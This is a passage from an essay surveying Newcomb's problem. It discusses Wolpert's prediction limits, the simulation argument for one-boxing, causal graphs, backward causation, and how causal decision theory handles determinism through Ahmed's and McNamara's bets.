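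The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result (Wolpert 2007, *Physical limits of inference*). He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe. He showed that every such device has some yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly, however it is set up. For example, take a computer that displays its answer at noon in a deterministic, classical universe. Let G be the set of all possible noon states of the universe in which the display shows "yes", and let H be the set of states that these lead to by one o'clock. Suppose we ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If it answers "yes", the universe is in G, so it will be in H and the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe is not in G. Classical laws never lead two different states to the same later one,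 so the universe will be outside H and the answer is wrong again.

The theorem holds however fast the computer is, and even if someone has programmed the correct answer into it. Wolpert later called some of these proofs "almost trivial" (Wolpert 2017, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*). The question about H is about the computer's own display, so the theorem does not make your choice between the boxes unpredictable. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, a device that always answers correctly about it is mathematically possible. Logic alone therefore does not rule out a perfect predictor of one person's choice, though the laws of physics might not allow anyone to build one.

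The predictor only has to keep its forecast secret until you have chosen. Aaronson suggests sealing the forecast in an envelope that the person can open afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box hides the forecast. If both boxes were transparent, you could see the forecast and defy it by taking both boxes when you saw the million and only one box when you did not.

The predictor may have to hide more than the forecast, because someone who knew both its theory and the facts the theory needed could work out the forecast without being told. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes notes recording the logician Kurt Gödel's view that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. Gödel concluded that the theory exists and that "no mischievous person will learn it".

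*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that any deterministic program that must finish its forecast within a stated time will be wrong about some experiment. The paper constructs such an experiment, which runs the program on a description of the experiment itself and then does the opposite of what the program forecasts. If the program tried to forecast the result by simulation, it would have to simulate itself making the forecast. A participant who had the predictor's program and data, and enough time to run it, could also do the opposite of what it predicted. But a predictor with more computing power than its participants can simulate them without their being able to simulate it. People with pencil and paper, for example, could not simulate a machine that simulates brains.

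### You may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor hides its forecast and simulates you well enough to be right almost every time. Aaronson and Neal independently argued that this gives you a causal reason to take one box. Aaronson points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. To predict you reliably whatever method you use, the predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you. If that copy is conscious, it too seems to be facing the two boxes and deciding what to do, so you cannot tell whether you are the copy or the original.

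If you are the real participant, the box is already full or empty, and taking only one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and your choice determines whether it does. By choosing one box, you add $1,000,000 to the real participant's winnings, whatever the real participant does later. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose you care about the real participant's winnings either way. Then under CDT:

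U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

This is positive when s is greater than 1/1,001. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the formula, and there is no backward causation, because the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box. EDT also recommends one-boxing, and Neal calculates the advantage as $999,000 × R when s is one half, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence that your counterpart will choose the same way.

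The argument assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together and not on what it is made of. Anyone who is sure that a simulation would feel nothing can be sure of not being one. Neal thinks such a person should treat the simulation like the category predictor and take both boxes. But the threshold is so low that even slight doubt is enough to favor one-boxing. If you think there is only a 0.01 probability that the simulation is conscious, and that if it is, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, then s is 0.005 and the expected payoff from one-boxing is still about $4,000 higher.

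The even split is also open to question. Neal asks whether two identical runs of an AI program would create two conscious beings or one, but does not settle it. Again, the exact figure hardly matters as long as s stays above 0.001.

It matters more whose money you value. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has chosen. If, as the simulation, you would not care what the real participant wins, your choice matters to you only if you are real, and CDT recommends both boxes as usual. Neal finds this indifference bizarre because the two of you have nearly identical thoughts and you never know which you are. He adds that you change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their own future. The comparison is weakened by the fact that you will become your future self, while the simulation will never become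 the real participant. Still, the argument requires little concern for the real participant. If you are equally likely to be either one, it works as long as the simulation values each dollar the real participant wins at more than a tenth of a cent.

A more serious objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because someone who might be the simulation does not know that the predictor has already acted. Neal accepts that one could define the problem to require this knowledge, but he argues that near-perfect prediction would then be impossible. CDT recommends one box if the simulation version counts as a Newcomb problem, and if it does not, there is no genuine case with an accuracy of 0.9999 for people to have intuitions about. Either way, he thinks, the appeal of one-boxing at very high accuracy does not support EDT.

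This conclusion depends on the claim that near-perfect prediction needs a conscious simulation, which Neal makes plausible but does not prove. In Schwarz's amnesia case, the predictor uses your choice from the day before and needs no simulation. But if the experimenter told you the same story on both days, you could not tell which day it was, and the same causal argument would apply. A better counterexample would be a model that captured how you reason about the boxes but was too simple to be conscious. If such a model could be right 9,999 times in 10,000, EDT and CDT would disagree even at that accuracy. Neal's examples of stray memories and broken pencils are reasons to doubt that such a model could be so accurate, at least for people who have not made up their minds.

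### When randomising pays

If each simulation is somewhat unreliable, the predictor might run several and go with the majority. Neal shows that you may then do best by leaving your choice partly to chance. Suppose there are three simulations, and they and the real participant each take one box with probability p, independently of one another. The predictor fills the opaque box if at least two of the simulations take one box, which has probability:

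q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real participant's expected winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). These are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p = 0.999833. The participant therefore does best by taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box.

The gain exists because a single simulation that takes both boxes does not lose the participant the million if the other two take only one. The real participant can therefore have a small chance of collecting the extra $1,000 and an even smaller chance of losing the million because two simulations take both boxes.

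The same probability comes out when you reason from inside the problem. With three simulations and one real participant, your credence that you are real is 1/4. If you are a simulation, your choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore:

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

This is zero at the same value of p. If all four of you used a slightly higher p, taking both boxes would be better, and if you all used a slightly lower p, taking one box would be better. With only one simulation, any chance of taking both boxes lowers the expected winnings, so always taking one box is best.

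Neal thinks this refutes the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must make a single choice. But his calculation requires the random draws to be independent. If you instead chose by adding up the digits of your phone number, accurate simulations would get the same total and make the same choice as you. You would then lose the million whenever you took the extra $1,000.

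## Whether a choice can be a cause of an earlier prediction

If you might be the predictor's simulation, your choice may help to fill the box by ordinary causation. For other versions of Newcomb's problem, several philosophers have challenged two-boxers' assumption that the choice has no effect on the prediction. Their arguments depend partly on how the predictor works and partly on what it means for one event to cause another.

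### Three causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. In every graph of Newcomb's problem, your choice and the prediction each have an arrow to your winnings. The graphs differ in whether and how they connect the choice to the prediction. In the common-cause graph, some earlier state of your mind has arrows to both the choice and the prediction. In the backward graph, an arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. In the unconnected graph, neither influences the other and nothing influences both.

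An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(A). P(full | one box) is your credence that the opaque box is full on learning that someone took one box. P(full | do(one box)) is the probability that it would be full if something from outside made them take one box. Suppose that half of all people take one box and that, in the first two graphs, the predictor is right 90% of the time:

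| Graph | P(full) on learning of one box / both | P(full) on setting one box / both | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Both boxes |
| Backward | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | One box |
| Unconnected | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Both boxes |

The common-cause and backward graphs fit the same records, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching people choose, but an experiment might distinguish them. If people chose by flipping a coin, and the predictor could not foresee the result in any ordinary way, its accuracy would fall to 50% under the common-cause graph and stay at 90% under the backward one.

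In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), Mackie sorted the cases by what might explain the predictor's success. If the player's character already fixes the choice, Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what the player should do. As Neal reports, he softened this for cases where character does not rigidly fix the choice and the predictor is therefore imperfect. Repeated games could give a player reason to build a reputation for taking one box, but Mackie regarded them as outside the spirit of the problem. He allowed that backward causation would justify one-boxing, but called it an "extravagant assumption". Phyllis McKay later considered a predictor that cheats by changing the contents after seeing the choice. The choice would then affect the box by ordinary forward causation.

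Mackie concluded that no situation fits the whole problem. However, a person's character can influence both the prediction and the choice without fixing the choice, which gives the common-cause graph. The category predictor's accuracy of 0.77 is enough for evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to disagree.

### Whether the two sides are playing different games

Gregory Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box, asking why anyone would fight a godlike being. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different games. Let y be your choice and g the prediction. In the one-boxer's game, the probability of each combination is:

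P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

The predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and you set P(y), the probability of each choice. In the two-boxer's game you still set P(y), but the predictor sets only P(g), and the two are independent:

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

You cannot play both games at once. If the predictor's accuracy is R for either choice, it forecasts one-boxing with probability R when you take one box and 1 − R when you take both. Independence would make these probabilities equal, so R would have to be 0.5, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that specifying the game removes the paradox. They add that nothing changes if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice.

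Neal replies that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. Two-boxers accept that the choice and the prediction are correlated, and they attribute the correlation to a common cause. Intervening on the choice turns the common-cause graph into the unconnected graph, which CDT uses only to compare the effects of acts. Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid causation, which they call controversial, so their analysis cannot represent a correlation that an intervention would break. They have shown that the two calculations use different probabilities, as Lewis intended.

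### When the decision comes before the prediction

A common-cause graph can also support one-boxing if the common cause is your own decision. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, defends this view after decades as an "ardent two-boxer". He separates the decision, a mental event, from the act of reaching for the boxes.

He develops the idea through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems impossible to form the intention.

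Spohn thinks you can form the intention to drink if you really decide before midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Its effects are $10,000 and a few hours of illness, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. Similarly, if you decide how many boxes to take before the predictor examines you, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box brings you the million. If you leave the decision out of the causal graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the prediction. Spohn attributes this apparent arrow to the common cause and denies that anything works backward in time.

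His argument does not commit him to EDT. He would still smoke if a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

However, people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that they may discover there that they were already committed, much as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider an old view and reach a different conclusion. If someone does this after the predictor has acted, an arrow from the new decision to the prediction would have to run backward in time. Spohn's argument for committing early is good, and CDT can accept it, but it does not help someone who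 arrives undecided.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to him, reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph. Functional decision theory similarly adds the output of an algorithm to the graph.

### A cheque too small to see

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, imagines a predictor for which he thinks the backward graph is right. In a classical, deterministic universe, creatures far smaller than atoms measure the particles in your body and use the measurements to predict your choice 24 hours ahead. They then place a cheque for either £1,000,000 or nothing, too small for any human instrument to detect, in a box on your kitchen table. Beside it is an ordinary cheque for £1,000. You have one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it, and everyone who has left it has received the million.

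The creatures could not warn you of their prediction, because any change they make takes at least 24 hours and one minute to grow large enough for a person to notice. This delay also prevents contradictions, such as arranging your own grandfather's early death. If your choice affects the past, its influence reaches back at most 24 hours, and the creatures need longer than that to affect your world.

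Schmidt accepts that no matter or energy travels into the past, and that the earlier state of your body leads to both the prediction and the choice. But he argues that under determinism, the earlier state of the universe is a common cause of any two events, so if a common cause were enough to rule out causation between them, nothing would ever cause anything else. He is right, but this does not show that the choice causes the prediction, because two events with a common cause may or may not also be related as cause and effect.

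Schmidt's positive argument is about how people would describe the situation. Suppose the predictor is a robot that kills one of the creatures if it foresees you taking the £1,000, and you know this but take the money anyway. Schmidt thinks a court would convict you of murder, because people hold someone responsible for an event only if that person's act caused it. A physicist could explain the killing in terms of particles, but nearly everyone else would find it more useful to say that your greed caused it. However, a two-boxer on the jury could reply that the victim had been dead for a day when you took the money, and that leaving it would not have saved her. The verdict therefore depends on whether your choice caused her death, which is the point in dispute.

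Neal denies that Schmidt's story involves backward causation in the ordinary sense. He also objects to the one-minute limit, saying that if the argument needs it, the paper is "self-refuting", because it took more than a minute to write. Schmidt gives reasons to think that classical laws allow the creatures in his story, but he has not proved it.

### Where the direction of causation comes from

The basic laws of physics do not settle this dispute, because they barely distinguish past from future. If you film planets orbiting a star, the motion on screen obeys Newton's laws whether the film runs forward or backward. Some rare particle processes differ between the two directions, but physicists do not think they explain why milk mixes into coffee and never separates. If we can influence the future and not the past, the reason must be something other than these basic laws.

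The philosophers David Albert, in *Time and Chance* (2000), and Barry Loewer look for it in statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles. A macrostate describes a system by large-scale features such as temperature, and a microstate gives the exact condition of every particle. Entropy measures how many microstates fit a macrostate. Suppose you see a half-melted ice cube in a glass of warm water and treat all the microstates that fit what you see as equally likely. Nearly all of them lead to a more melted cube in ten minutes, as expected. But because the laws are symmetric in time, nearly all of them also come from a more melted cube ten minutes ago, which is absurd.

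Albert's solution is to add the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. If you count only the microstates that fit both the present macrostate and that initial one, you get sensible conclusions about the past as well as the future.

Loewer uses the same probabilities to explain influence. He holds the present macrostate fixed, except for the tiny difference in your brain between one decision and another, and compares the probabilities of other events under each decision. The present contains many records of the past, such as footprints, photographs and memories. Given the universe's low-entropy beginning, these records make the large-scale past nearly certain whatever you decide. Nothing comparable fixes the future, so a tiny difference in your brain can make a large difference to what happens later.

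The account leaves the past partly dependent on your decision. If the laws are deterministic and you hold them fixed, a different decision requires a different microscopic past. Albert and Loewer accept this consequence, but generally reply that nobody could use such influence, because nobody could know which microscopic differences a decision would bring.

In the standard problem, their account appears to favour taking both boxes. A million dollars in a closed box is part of the present macrostate, so Loewer's method holds it fixed while you compare your choices. Schmidt's cheque, however, is too small to belong to the macrostate. Given the creatures and their methods, the million is very probable if you decide to leave the £1,000 and very improbable if you decide to take it. So the account seems to imply that your choice influences the earlier cheque, and that you could use this influence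 to get rich. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that the usual reply, that such influence is useless, depends on what kinds of predictor exist.

Nothing here requires a physical process that runs backward. Some interpretations of quantum theory do propose one, in which later measurements influence earlier states.

### Evidence that overrides known chances

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues that we should understand causation from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. His argument relies on a tension he sees in Lewis's views. Lewis held that your credence in an outcome should normally match what you know of its objective chance, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He made an exception for evidence that comes from the outcome itself, such as a reliable crystal ball would provide. Lewis thought that if you knew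 a fair coin would land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses, it would be an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of one half in heads.

Price describes a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. A reliable informant with a crystal ball tells you that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when you bet. If you go by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. If you go by the informant, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis's exception supports betting on tails.

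Now suppose you may also decline to bet. The informant's evidence then concerns only the tosses you bet on, so it is conditional on your act. CDT does not let you weight outcomes by credences conditional on the act. Price argues that the only credence left is one half, so CDT recommends heads. If so, adding the option to refuse a free bet reverses CDT's recommendation, even though nobody would take that option.

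A causal theorist can question this step. If you already expect to bet, your credence in tails is high without assuming any act. Let b be your credence that you will bet, and suppose the coin is an ordinary fair one when you do not:

P(heads) = 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49b

Betting on tails is better when P(heads) is below 1/3, which happens when b is above about 0.34. So CDT can recommend tails to anyone who expects to bet. But its advice then depends on how confident you are that you will accept free money, and that dependence is also hard to defend.

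In Price's last version, the opaque box will hold the million if a coin tossed at midnight lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. The informant says that the coin lands tails for 99% of those who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The causal theorist now has a better reply. Someone who wins by betting on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads, but a one-boxer who gets the million would apparently have got it anyway, plus $1,000, by taking both boxes. Lewis said he had no firm views about agents who foresee chance events, and set such cases aside. Price objects that CDT then avoids defeat only by "withdrawing from the field".

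His own solution is to define causation by its role in decisions. B depends causally on A if an expert reasoner, deciding whether to bring about A, would treat A as evidence for B:

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

If one-boxing is still evidence of the million from this standpoint, it is also a cause of the million, and CDT recommends taking one box. Price allows his opponents to keep the usual concept of causation, but he thinks they must then accept exceptions to CDT, just as Lewis accepted exceptions to the Principal Principle.

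The analogy is inexact. Chances guide what you believe, but defenders of CDT and EDT can agree about everything you should believe in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about which beliefs should guide the choice. A causal theorist can follow the crystal ball when forming credences and still ask which act brings about more money. Price challenges the causal theorist to explain why that question matters when acting on the answer reliably leads to less money. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

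The definition may also seem to imply that declining a cigarette can cause you not to have a cancer gene. Price answers that a correlation is relevant to a decision only if it would survive random assignment, a test similar to the coin experiment. If people were randomly assigned to smoke or abstain, the abstainers would carry the gene as often as the smokers, so that correlation would disappear. But a seer who perceives the future would still be right about people randomly assigned to take one box or two.

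He justifies this by the position of someone who is deciding, who cannot treat their act as the effect of something they could already know about, because they could find out what it was and do the opposite. The philosopher Michael Dummett had made a related point about influencing the past. In his example, young men spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days returning, and their chief dances for all six days to make them brave. Dancing after the hunt is over makes sense only if the chief cannot learn how it went before he decides whether to dance.

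Price says that ordinary predictors would fail to foresee random choices, so by his random test, semi-realistic versions of Newcomb's problem belong with the smoking gene case. The category predictor would do no better than chance if a coin made the choices, so by this test you should take both boxes, as Neal recommends. Price disagrees with causal theorists about predictors that would still succeed if a coin made the choices.

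### Foreknowledge and time travel

The clearest case of such a predictor is someone who sees the future. Neal excludes seers from the problem by definition, but Craig, a philosopher of religion, uses the problem to illustrate the question of whether God's foreknowledge leaves people free. If a seer's vision is an effect of what you later do, the backward graph is correct and CDT recommends taking one box. The same is true if a time traveller watches you choose and then goes back to fill the box. Whether foreknowledge without any such mechanism should count as causation remains open.

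*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) discusses a harder case, which involves time travel and comes from Nikk Effingham. Your future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone else. Nobody can change the past, so war looks likely. But the report could be false. If people deceive you into believing that a war has happened, poison you with polonium and send you back in time, the same visit takes place and everyone else lives. Effingham thinks it is rational to stage this hoax.

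In a causal graph, the war and the hoax each have an arrow to the visit. Once you know that the visit has happened, learning that there will be a hoax makes a war less likely, just as learning that a sprinkler was on makes it less likely that rain wet the lawn. EDT therefore favours the hoax if the stakes are high enough. But the hoax does not prevent a war, so CDT seems to recommend against poisoning anyone.

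Effingham thinks that CDT should recommend the hoax too, because causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. Price relies on a similar claim. Bourne and Caddick Bourne deny that this is a reason to abandon the usual causal advice, and argue that a causal theorist can consistently follow that advice even with information from the future. They think each side in a Newcomb problem risks looking absurd for missing out on money, but that this doesn't make either side irrational.

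The hoax case also exposes an ambiguity in CDT. Under CDT, you hold fixed whatever your act does not cause. The visit is in your past and you remember it, but if there is a hoax, the hoax causes it. Suppose that only a war or a hoax could have produced the visit. If you hold the visit fixed, then without a hoax there must be a war, and the hoax seems to save everyone. If you let it vary, then without a hoax there might have been no visitor and no war, and the poisoning achieves nothing.

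## Supposing a different choice when the laws are deterministic

Even without time travel, it can be unclear what CDT should hold fixed if determinism is true. Your choice causes neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, but you cannot hold both fixed while supposing that you choose differently.

### Why something has to change

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates the puzzle with an example. Suppose you did not blink while reading the last sentence. It seems true that if you had blinked, the distant past would have been just the same and the laws would still have held. A further principle, closure, is that if several things would have been true had you blinked, then anything they jointly entail would have been true too. Under determinism, the distant past and the laws jointly entail that you did not blink. It follows that if you had blinked, you would not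 have blinked.

One response is to accept this and treat all talk of what would have happened in a deterministic world as empty. Dorr finds this implausible. If you know how some dominoes are arranged, you can work out how many would fall if someone pushed the first, and you reason in much the same way whether or not the laws are deterministic. Gallow (2023) adds in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that, on this view, CDT would give every option the same value, so no choice could be irrational.

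Lewis's formula for CDT has a related problem, because he described the dependency hypotheses it uses as maximally specific. McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, quotes Brian Hedden's point that if a hypothesis can include anything your act does not cause, it can include the exact past and the laws. Such a hypothesis contradicts every option except one, so the formula leaves the values of the others undefined. CDT therefore has to let something vary that your choice does not cause.

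### A small miracle or a slightly different past

Lewis lets the laws vary. Suppose Nixon did not press the start button on his washing machine, and you ask what would have happened if he had. Lewis considers a situation that matches the real world exactly until shortly before Nixon would have pressed it. Then a small "miracle" (an exception to the actual laws) occurs, such as one extra neuron firing in Nixon's brain, and he presses the button. Everything afterwards follows the actual laws, so an hour later his clothes are clean. Lewis denies that Nixon's act would cause the miracle, since the miracle happens just before the act.

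Lewis rejected the alternative of keeping the laws and changing the past because he thought the past would have to change too much. He wrote that there are "altogether too many opportunities for little differences to give rise to bigger ...".

Dorr thinks this sensitivity helps the alternative. In the best deterministic theories, if the universe starts in a state close enough to its real initial state, its history will stay as close to the real one as you like for as long as you like. Chaos then allows the two histories to separate quickly. For each number on a roulette wheel, some history matches ours almost perfectly until someone spins the wheel, and then the ball lands on that number. The firing of neurons seems similarly sensitive. Dorr therefore expects that, for almost any ordinary act you did not perform, some lawful history leads to it and differs from ours only microscopically until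 just before the act.

Dorr cannot prove this. His argument relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, once you know the large-scale state of the world now, knowing its large-scale past adds almost nothing to what you can predict about its large-scale future. There are also exceptions. A big comet's path would have had to be different for weeks or years beforehand for it to have hit Washington yesterday. Dorr suggests that in such cases we can let the comet's path vary and hold fixed only the approximate history of the Earth.

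Dorr denies that blinking would cause the past to be different just because the distant past would have been different had you blinked. Lewis's account also requires the recent past to differ, during a short transition before the act, and Lewis did not count that as backward causation. Like Dorr's account, the statistical-mechanical account of Albert and Loewer keeps the laws, but it holds much less of history fixed.

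Dorr's main argument for holding the laws fixed concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law L, and Nancy, who wrongly believes that L has exceptions. L is true, and nobody gave Frank a glass of water at their debate. On Lewis's account, if someone had given him one, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and Nancy would have been right. This is hard to believe. It would also let Frank console himself about any foolish thing he had done, since his life's work would have been wrong if he had not done it.

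Dorr considers whether a similar case could count against his own view. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that no glass will stand on a particular lectern. Dorr has to say that putting a glass there would have made her wrong. He finds this much less strange, since she chose a claim about that very lectern. The laws may be simple enough for people to state and defend, but an exact description of the early universe that entailed where a glass would stand would be far too complicated for anyone to grasp.

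### Whether causal decision theory "violates physics"

The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* begins with the common objection that taking one box doesn't change what is in the other. To argue this, you have to compare what you do with what would have happened if you had done something else. On Lewis's account, that hypothetical scenario breaks the laws of physics.

This proves too much as a general objection to CDT, because anyone who says that a cup would have broken if you had dropped it faces the same choice between a miracle and a different past. So does a one-boxer who tells a two-boxer, "If you had taken one box, you would have found the million." Supposing that a law fails is also different from predicting that it will. Lewis's miracle is a way of describing the alternative, and it doesn't change the answer in the washing machine case.

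CDT does not need miracles either. Dorr keeps the laws fixed and still defends two-boxing, because he also holds fixed the large-scale history, which includes the money in the box. EDT does not have to choose between a miracle and a different past, because it uses credences conditional on each act and so considers only ways the world might actually be. This is an advantage when the miracle or the change in the past affects the payoffs.

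### A bet on the past

Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, constructed a case of this kind. Billie offers Suzie two bets on P, and Suzie must take one. P is the proposition that the past state of the world determines that Suzie takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the actual laws lead from the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, to Suzie lowering her hand now. Because P refers to the actual laws, its truth in any imagined situation depends only on the ancient state of the world in that situation. A miracle in Suzie's brain a moment before she chooses would not change whether P is true.

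Under Lewis's account, then, P would have the same truth value whichever bet she took. If p is her credence in P, CDT gives:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2. P is then false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose, over Bet 2, which she is certain to win. EDT recommends Bet 2.

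A causal theorist might want to delete the two outcomes that cannot happen, winning $10 and losing $10. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that a theory using Lewis's counterfactuals cannot delete them. Before choosing, Suzie has some credence that P is true. If P would be true whichever bet she took, she must have the same credence that Bet 1 would win her $10.

Someone who follows Price could say instead that Suzie's choice influences the ancient past, because the correlation would remain even if she chose freely. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. But this view implies that every act in a deterministic world causes all the past events that determined it. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation.

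A committed two-boxer might accept Bet 1 by the same causal dominance reasoning that supports taking both boxes from a perfect predictor. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes, but everyone he asked about the bets, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Causal theorists agreed, and denied that CDT recommended Bet 1. He also thinks two-boxers can dismiss a perfect predictor as science fiction, whereas many sensible people believe their choices are both free and determined.

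However, the bet is less ordinary than this suggests, because the example works only if the payoff depends on P itself, even in the imagined situation where a miracle breaks the link between P and Suzie's hand. If Billie instead settled the bet by looking at Suzie's hand and inferring whether P is true, raising her hand would cause her to lose $1 and lowering it would cause her to win $1, so CDT would recommend Bet 2. The payoff could depend on P itself if Suzie cared only about saying something true. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz discusses a version in which raising or lowering your hand affirms or denies a statement.

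One could also say that Suzie is not free if determinism is true, and that CDT therefore makes no recommendation. Ahmed replies that the problem does not require determinism. Suppose the laws only make it 80% likely that the past state favoured the bet she actually takes. If the past favoured Bet 2, Bet 1 wins $3 and Bet 2 wins $1. Otherwise, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $3. CDT rates Bet 1 higher by $2 for any fixed credence about which bet the past favoured, but she can expect to lose 20 cents given that she takes Bet 1 and to win 20 cents given that she takes Bet 2. This version is less damaging to CDT because neither bet is certain to lose, and because the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, where causal theorists already accept this kind of result.

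### A bet on the laws

In McNamara's version of Ahmed's second case, L is the proposition that some particular deterministic regularities are the laws of nature, and you are almost certain that L is true. The case needs no proposition about what you are determined to do. You can bet for or against L, and you get $1 if you win and nothing if you lose. You should surely bet for L, but CDT with Lewis's miracles permits you to bet against it.

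To see why, suppose that you would win if you bet for L. There are two ways this could be so:

1. You do bet for L, and L is true. The past and L then determine that you bet for it. If you had bet against L, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and you would have won.
2. You actually bet against L, but if you had bet for it, L would have been true. In that imagined situation, the past and L lead you to bet for L. The actual past is the same, yet you bet against L, so L must actually be false. You therefore win the bet you made.

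Either way, if betting for L would win, betting against it would win too. Your credence that you would win by betting against L must therefore be at least as high as your credence that you would win by betting for it. Since the only prize is $1, these credences are also the expected values:

U(for L) = credence that betting for L would win

U(against L) = credence that betting against L would win

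So CDT permits you to bet against L, and requires it if you have any credence that L would be false whichever bet you made.

Suppose your credence in L is 0.99, you are sure that you will bet for it, and if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you made. Betting for L then has an expected value of 99 cents. Betting against L has an expected value of $1, because you would win whether or not L is actually true. If L is actually false, it would still be false. If L is actually true, your betting against it would have required a miracle, so L would have been false. If you are instead sure that you will bet against L, betting for it has an expected value of 0 and betting against it has an expected value of 1 cent. Betting against L is a cent better in both cases, although in the second you are 99% sure that you will lose.

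Dorr takes this case as further support for holding the laws fixed. If L would have the same truth value whatever you did, betting for L is worth 99 cents and betting against it is worth 1 cent. His account also gives the intuitive answer about Suzie. If she had taken the other bet, the ancient past would have been slightly different and P would have had the opposite truth value. So under CDT, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

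Ahmed objects that this version of CDT is arbitrary, because it lets Suzie's choice make a difference to a past that it does not cause. Dorr replies that no theory can hold fixed everything beyond our causal influence, since the past and the laws are both beyond it. I think this is a good answer, but it means that a causal theorist cannot defend two-boxing just by saying that the choice does not cause the prediction. They also have to say why the prediction belongs to the part of the past that we hold fixed.

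### Holding both the laws and the past fixed

Williamson and Sandgren (2021) argue in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that Dorr's account only moves the problem from L to claims about the past. They imagine a scientist who believes in determinism and is almost certain of H, a claim that the universe was once in a particular state. The scientist must endorse or deny H. If H is exact enough to determine the choice, the argument about L also applies to H. On Dorr's account, a scientist who endorses H would have been right to deny it, because denying it would have required a different past. CDT therefore permits the scientist to deny H.

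The objection does not apply to most claims about the past. If H were only the claim that the early universe was hot and dense, it would still be true if the past had been microscopically different. H has to be an extremely detailed claim, of a kind Dorr thinks nobody could formulate, let alone confirm by experiment. Williamson and Sandgren answer that a decision theory should handle far-fetched cases, and that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too. The objection is sound if CDT must cover every coherent case, but it gives us less reason to worry about decisions people could actually face.

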